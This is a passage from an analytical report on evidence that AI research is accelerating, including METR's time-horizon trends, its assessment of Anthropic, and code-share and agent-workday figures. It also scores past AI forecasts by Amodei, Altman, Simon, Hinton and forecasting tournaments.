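| METR, January 2026, newer tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Latest trend | About 110 days |

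METR's two January estimates both start in 2023, and changing the tasks seems to account for most of the 34-day difference between them. The uncertainty range for the 131-day estimate extended as low as 107 days, so the latest figure is compatible with a doubling time that hasn't changed since January. The time horizon is therefore good evidence that AI is improving faster than it was a few years ago, but weak evidence that it sped up again in 2026, as many insiders say it did.

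METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that doubles every model's horizon doesn't change how fast horizons grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

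Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying a task's length by ten doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so it is much easier for AI to progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Some of the rapid doubling in time horizons before 2025 may have come from models moving through this easy range. This can't explain the increase from one hour to 27 hours, because the models were already past that range.

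A more serious doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task AI can do at 80% reliability. The benchmark-based figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, the figures would grow at the same rate, and the gap would matter little for acceleration. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, partly because researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which hides some of the progress. Still, Naam's figures are a reason to doubt that METR's doubling time applies to whole jobs.

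### A second measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic has its own version, which it also applies to models it hasn't released. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

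METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the estimate of 1.4 are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

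Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. It also depends on every point on the index being equally hard to gain. If gaining ten points is easier near the top of the scale than lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration.

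Public data alone make a weaker case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the released models could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos (Anthropic described its preview version in April 2026) and the same pace before and after. Such a jump brings progress forward once without making later progress faster. Mowshowitz says the unreleased models rule this out because they continue above the old trend. If so, insiders had good evidence for acceleration that outsiders lacked.

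Outsiders still can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers can judge the process, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of the data. METR called its conclusion highly uncertain and said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it.

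OpenAI's numbers are harder to interpret because its progress seems to have accelerated on one measure but not on two others. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text recently improved faster than the earlier trend would suggest, but that Epoch's index and a similar one called MCI show no such change. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use the extra text they can generate while working on a problem. If so, a model could improve sharply at prediction without a matching improvement on tests.

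Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up research, which suggests it was not trying to exaggerate its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the risk report Anthropic published in August described a significant speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace of research. A confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

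### How AI could speed up its own development

The main explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three stages:

1. A better model does more of the work of AI research.
2. The extra work, combined with computing power for experiments, produces more research progress.
3. That progress leads to a better model, and the loop starts again.

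A loop like this accelerates progress only if research speeds up faster than improvements get harder to find. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement tends to take more work than the last. Suppose each new model doubles the amount of useful research labour, but the company has no extra computing power, so research gets only 46% faster. If each improvement takes 30% more research than the last, it will arrive in 1.3 ÷ 1.46, or 89%, of the time the last one took, and progress will accelerate. But if each takes 60% more, it will need 1.6 ÷ 1.46, or 110%, of the time, and progress will slow down even though AI does more and more of the work.

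The 46% comes from a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that several people in this debate use. It makes the speed of research proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, with exponents that are informed guesses. By this formula, if computing power stays the same, making researchers twice as productive makes research only about 46% faster (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), and doubling the speed of research would take about 3.5 times as much labour.

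Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks doubling the overall pace of progress would take a far larger increase in labour. Capabilities also depend on the computing power used in training, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so the required increase in labour is the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. She compares this to every Anthropic researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

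Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. She notes that Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure. The match offers only limited support, because people are bad at estimating such gains and her answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Under Greenblatt's formula, for example, the same doubling of progress implies 3.5 times as much labour.

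METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the separate computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of this when they suddenly have many more ideas to test. If labour and computing power for experiments both double, research goes twice as fast, whereas doubling labour alone would speed it up by only 46%. By this reasoning, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

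Tadepalli may be right about the proportions, though he infers the growth in experiment compute from the company's incentives. His argument is consistent with the finding that progress sped up, but if he is right, a runaway loop is less likely, because a company can copy AIs that do research much more easily than it can build data centres.

### Agent-workdays and lines of code

In September, OpenAI said its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. The typical researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and the heaviest-spending tenth were each spending at least $7,000 a day. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, interpreted the 3.1 figure as more than three days of research output for every day a human works.

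OpenAI measured the agents' effort rather than how much research they produced. An agent can put in effort without producing much, for example by spending a day on an idea that doesn't work or by repeating an experiment because nobody checked whether another agent had already done it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". It also says that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025. That is closer to a measure of research, but more experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries.

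OpenAI's November figures are more informative because they show which tasks AI can and can't do. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. Some researchers were by then spending up to $23,000 a day on agents. This shows that they find agents worth using, but doesn't by itself show how much agents speed up research.

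Anthropic's best-known figure is that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what this might mean for research.

Suppose a project needs five days of coding and five days of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI did all the coding instantly, the project would still take five days, only twice as fast as before. Researchers can do somewhat better if they redesign projects to use more code and less other work. Kwa used a standard economic formula in which output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. He found that this result hardly changed when he varied how easily code could substitute for other work.

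Putting 2.8 into Greenblatt's formula, which allows for computing power, gives research that is about 1.8 times as fast. On these assumptions, AI progress goes less than twice as fast even though Anthropic writes eight times as much code.

The true figure could be lower still. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same task, and in one small sample from early 2025, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when allowed to use AI. Correcting for that would bring the gain per researcher down to around two. Staff may also write code they barely need because it has become easy and fun to produce. Kwa has seen this at METR, where people build things like elaborate charts of how a project's tasks depend on one another. On the other hand, he assumed that AI helped only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. He settled on about 2.5 as a reasonable estimate of the gain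 from coding agents, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

Kwa estimated a gain of 2.5 times in July, Cotra estimated about ten times in November, and Anthropic staff said about 12. AI improved considerably between these estimates, and Kwa counted only coding, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. Anyone who quotes one of these numbers should say which kind of gain it describes and how it was estimated.

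### The programmers who thought they were faster

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them faster, which shows why staff estimates need checking. The developers brought tasks from open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for, so the result is unlikely to be due to developers saving AI for particular kinds of work.

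The developers took longer to finish when they could use AI, but they also appear to have written more lines of code, according to Kwa's analysis of ten of them. This is a good reason not to measure productivity by code output, at least with the tools of early 2025.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but a growing share of developers refused to take part, even at $50 an hour, if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study was therefore missing the developers and tasks that AI probably helped most, so its results would tend to underestimate the benefit.

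The refusals are evidence that AI speeds developers up, because people don't usually turn down paid work to keep a tool that slows them down, although the developers in the original trial also thought AI was helping. Kwa attributes part of the 2025 slowdown to inexperience with AI, which isn't a problem at Anthropic.

Even people who do gain from AI can misjudge how much, because they can't see how long the same task would have taken without it. They may notice the typing they saved but forget the time they spent correcting the result. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey estimated, looking back, that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time of the trial in which experienced developers got slower with AI. The two groups did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the respondents'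 estimate of a factor of 2 for March 2026.

The same problem affects surveys inside AI companies. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR cited the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and how hard it is for people to answer accurately. A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning some internal projects to older models for a few weeks, though this would be expensive and very unpopular with researchers.

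### What could slow the feedback

The most common objection to runaway progress is that experiments need computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that a company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

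The researchers guessed that progress would be between two and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. Most thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queued for computing power. Small experiments would benefit most from extra labour, since writing the code is often most of the work. But they can't entirely replace large ones, because some techniques work only in large models.

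They also described ways of getting more out of the same computing power. AI systems doing research could catch subtle bugs, stop hopeless experiments early and read all the published research. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. One thought human researchers were already good at choosing experiments, while another expected large gains from fixing poor communication and coordination within companies. Forethought found all five through its authors' professional contacts and considered their views most typical of people who already expected fast progress.

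Even their lowest guess is a large acceleration, so AI progress could double in speed with computing power as its main constraint. Davidson argues that Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck objection, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power, but he still finds it plausible that computing power will become a constraint later. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew along with labour, Anthropic's speed-up is weaker evidence against that version than Davidson thinks.

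Another possible limit is research judgement, such as knowing which question to ask or which surprising result to trust. Companies train AI largely by rewarding success on tasks a computer can check, but a computer can't quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, research planning is still a minimal share of the work researchers give to agents.

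Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so AI judgement may be lagging but still improving. AI can also make up for some poor judgement by trying more ideas, but only if there is enough computing power to test them. Poor judgement therefore matters more when computing power is short, because a company can run fewer experiments and needs to choose them better.

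Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more broadly that many kinds of friction will keep the feedback from running away. METR's assessment is evidence against this for the near future. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check whether METR considered the kinds of friction Lambert predicts. One year of fast progress is also compatible with his view, because friction that grows with each improvement would show up later. According to the subtitle of Cotra's post, a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year", but this extrapolation works only if friction doesn't grow.

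### The chance of a threefold speed-up

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey. They asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

To make the question precise, they used "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much computing power to achieve the same result, effective compute has quadrupled. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

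The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Both groups thought success at day-long research tasks would be weak evidence, since many expected it by 2027 regardless. They agreed that a big acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and expected any rapid speed-up to come mostly from improvements made after a model's initial training.

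The percentages are very rough, because there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude on certain questions. They also predate METR's work at Anthropic, which surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. The forecasters would probably give higher numbers today. But Anthropic's estimated speed-up of 1.9 times is well short of three, and it has lasted only about a year at one company.

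## How accurate past predictions have been

Nobody will know before 2029 whether those forecasts of a threefold speed-up were accurate, but many older predictions about AI can already be checked. People outside the companies generally underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. Company leaders came closer, though they often predicted advances too early, and some have judged the accuracy of their own predictions generously.

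### How to score a prediction

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score. For one event, it is:

(stated probability − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 95% confident that an event will happen scores 0.90 if it doesn't and 0.0025 if it does. Someone who is 60% confident scores 0.36 if it doesn't and 0.16 if it does. The more confident forecaster's score is therefore about 0.16 better if the event happens and 0.54 worse if it doesn't.

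Forecasters can expect the best score under this formula if they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that something is 70% likely and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 95% to sound more convincing, she can expect a worse score of 0.27. A single score reveals little about her skill, because things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, so researchers average the scores over many questions. They also need everyone to answer the same questions, since anyone can get close to zero by predicting only what is obvious.

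A prediction without a date can't be scored, because if AGI hasn't come, the person who predicted it can always reply that it is still on its way. A prediction with a date also needs a definition of AGI, since the result can depend on which definition is used. A 2024 forecast of "AGI by the end of 2026" came true by Brockman's loose standard but looks set to fail by the standard in OpenAI's charter.

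Hedged wording also makes predictions hard to check. In October 2025 Pachocki said it was "possible" that AI was less than a decade from superintelligence, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that it was possible.

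Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by predicting what people will say. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts by named people, quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected at least one AI company to claim it had created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era more or less fulfils that prediction, however AGI is defined.

### What tournaments and surveys found

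From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the scores on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

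Four of those questions were about how well AI would do at mathematics problems, academic exams, reading comprehension and the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

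If each of the four results counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier scores average 0.82 and the specialists' 0.58. Both groups would have scored better, at 0.25, by giving every event a 50% chance. But four questions that all came out the same way are a small sample, and the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists on subjects such as climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Machines for pulling carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median specialist 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable power cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50.

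This makes the specialists' better record on AI harder to interpret. They may have understood AI better, or specialists in new technologies may tend to expect fast progress, which happened in AI but not in carbon capture.

Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, for which predicting no change gets a perfect score of zero, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median was no more accurate than extending the trend.

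AI Digest, which covers AI trends, surveyed a very different group at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. The 421 respondents, many of whom had found the survey through X or a newsletter, forecast where AI would be a year later. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so their outlook was closer to many insiders' than to the typical AI researcher's. Epoch AI reviewed how accurate their forecasts were.

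| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
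| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(Two of the tests have two starting scores because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open.)

The survey's respondents predicted test results well but underestimated revenue by half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

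Respondents also underestimated the risk that AI would help people make biological and chemical weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of that risk from medium to high, which it did. Some thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report the danger, but more of the error came from underrating how much a model could help someone with only basic training.

In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) ran an unusual test that can reveal overconfidence before anyone knows the answers. He asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for many of them he wanted a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. If readers are calibrated, about 90% of the ranges should contain the answer, so most of the ranges must overlap. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, no possible answer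 fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the readers were bound to be wrong.

Carlini's readers could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0% to 100%. Instead, he found them overconfident across his questions, whether they expected AGI to put everyone out of work or thought AI was a fad. Some even gave ranges that existing models had probably already passed. His readers aren't a representative sample of any group, but most were presumably more interested in AI than the average person, and they were still overconfident.

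In the most recent assessment, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that when a leader said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

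Todd, who had joined the LEAP panel, also scored his own forecasts. Three of the results fell within his stated ranges, and AI progressed much faster than he expected on the other two. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast something midway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that a test score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise by the same number of points, from 10% to 12%. Low scores on a new test tend to double, so the equivalent rise would have been from 10% to 20%.

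Progress was unusually fast during these 18 months, which favours anyone who habitually expects it to be. A leader making the same kind of forecast in a slow period would have looked much worse.

### Amodei and 90% of the code

Whether a prediction counts as accurate can depend heavily on its wording, as Amodei's best-known one shows. In March 2025 he said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months," and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He also expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and how to design it, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

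He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. Just over six months later, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to judge the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code in finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but AI's true share of all code would have to be more than twice Claude's estimate for the prediction to be right.

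If he meant Anthropic's code, he was closer to being right. Seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that staff added to the company's shared projects. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting scripts that were run once and thrown away would have brought the company's overall share nearer to 90%, but few people would read the prediction that way.

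In an interview with Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, Amodei nevertheless said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was more troubled by this claim than by the original miss. It advised readers not to put much trust in his offhand figures, particularly when he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast.

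The code prediction came roughly true at Anthropic, several months late. Fortune (2026) reports that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding tool, Claude Code, was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code there. A few months later, Anthropic announced a figure of more than 80%. Cherny may have been rounding up or counting something different, which is another reason to prefer published figures to remarks.

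Redwood Research interprets Amodei's original words as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months. On that reading, his Brier score is 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a 50% forecast but far better than the worst possible score of 1.

The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. Suppose a team keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand, while AI adds 9,000 lines of scripts and charts that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90% of the code without having replaced any of the old work. Kwa suggests that such code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. At 10%, the 9,000 added lines are worth 900 normal ones, so the team's output has not quite doubled.

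Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the prediction, reaches much the same view. It says that AI may by then have been producing 90% or more of all new lines of code, but that people were using it to make apps that otherwise wouldn't have existed. Amodei was eventually roughly right about the number, but anyone who took it to mean that AI would soon do 90% of programmers' work would have been misled.

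### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that he wanted to define that goal "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him calling the intern date "plausible". He also warned that the company "may totally fail".

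OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This is a lower standard than the one OpenAI first described. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Pachocki had said the near-term aim was an intern that could handle complete packages of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments. The 2026 definition doesn't require it to propose anything. Agents often needed help with tasks of just a few hours, so they presumably still rarely worked alone for several days.

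OpenAI offered some evidence that doesn't depend on its definition. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. An assistant that can help with failed experiments is useful, and many human interns also need help with a day's work. OpenAI probably reached the easier version of its goal on time. But the company wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, so outsiders can't be confident that it reached the harder version.

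Another forecast Altman made on the same occasion was too cautious. He expected AI to make "small new discoveries" by 2026 and possibly "big ones" by 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which is a big discovery by any normal standard and came well over a year early.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions partly with AI models, marks as misses Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Musk's is easier to judge, because in late 2025 AI still made mistakes on everyday tasks that most people would not make. Altman's depends on what "join the workforce" means. By January 2026, Cherny was submitting more than 20 code changes a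 day that Claude had written in full, but most companies had nothing comparable.

Some insiders prefer to name milestones without dates. One example, from the interviews by Field and colleagues, is AI completing 40-hour tasks. The best public models are now at about 27 hours, and if the recent trend holds, they will pass 40 within a few months. If people are still doing most of the important work in AI research at that point, task length was a poor sign of automation. Passing 40 hours won't show that anyone's forecast was accurate, because the milestone came without a date.

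### Simon in 1965 and Hinton in 2016

Experts were making confident predictions about AI long before there were AI companies. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, knew as much about AI as anyone at the time and had no product to sell. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to a modern definition of AGI. By 1985 they were nowhere near it. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

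Sceptics probably cite Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to modern deep learning, more than any other example. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than them. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals were still short of them.

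Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than people, and he also gave advice about jobs. The number of radiologists is evidence only about the advice. Hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better, because radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Anyone who followed the advice in 2016 would have missed out on a secure career. The prediction about ability was also too early, but showing that requires comparing the diagnoses made by software and radiologists.

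### Where the errors fall

The direction of the errors depends a great deal on what people were predicting. Todd's scoring covers most of the main kinds.

| Kind of prediction | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test | Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Programming test | Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
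| Research results | Typical AI researcher: a major unsolved mathematics problem by about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Use at work | Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

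(Todd's two test forecasts were higher than most.)

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematical research. The 2054 date comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like this by the end of 2027. He thought having a new idea might be much harder for AI than answering hard questions that someone has already solved. In mathematics, at least, it turned out to be only a little harder. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy" when Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025.

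Revenue also grew faster than some outsiders expected, but not always as fast as insiders did. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, the largest company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. OpenAI, however, seems to have overestimated its own revenue. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below its earlier projections. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also have been too high.

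Use of AI at work grew a little faster than most people expected, but jobs have changed much less than the boldest predictions implied. A study on the same list found that programmers using AI agents produced more code but didn't finish more software, because other people still had to review it all. People inside AI companies can easily overlook this kind of delay and mistake a new ability for a finished change in how people work. Amodei made this mistake in his prediction about code, as did Altman in his prediction about agents and Hinton in his advice to radiologists.

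Company leaders' reputation for hype therefore seems to come mainly from their predictions about how quickly other people would change their behavior. Their predictions about what AI models would be able to do have been much more accurate.

### Right, but for the right reasons?

A correct forecast is better evidence of understanding if the forecaster gave reasons in advance and they turned out to be right. Todd's article of March 2025 meets that standard fairly well. He named four sources of progress: larger initial training, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and building them into agents. He argued that all four would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. But his numerical forecasts underestimated the speed of progress.

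Amodei's case is less clear. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues had worked out that giving simple AI systems more data and computing power would make them better at all kinds of thinking. He says they predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people program. Both happened, and more data and computing power explain much of that success, but companies also needed newer methods, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

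In a later interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said the technology had gone roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". He also doubted he would have predicted "the specific direction of code", which has been Anthropic's greatest commercial success. An error of a year or two is very large for a forecast that powerful AI will arrive in two years, though it would be small for one about the next decade.

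Amodei's account also relies on his memory, and people tend to remember the predictions that came true. He recalled that others had made "unprincipled objections" to the 2019 forecasts, but he didn't mention any failed forecasts of his own. He may have had few, but nobody can tell without a complete list of his forecasts from the time.

Even guessing produces some impressive records. If 64 people answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right. That person may become well known for it. Thousands of people have made public predictions about AI, so it is no surprise that a few, like Schmidt, were right when nearly everyone else was wrong. One striking success is little evidence of skill unless the person's other predictions were accurate too.

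People who collect failures distort the record just as badly. AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 had come true. That one came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, who had bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Loud predictions are usually bold, and bold predictions often fail. Anyone who relied on that list would think AI had fallen short of everyone's expectations, but Todd's broader comparison shows that most forecasters expected too little.

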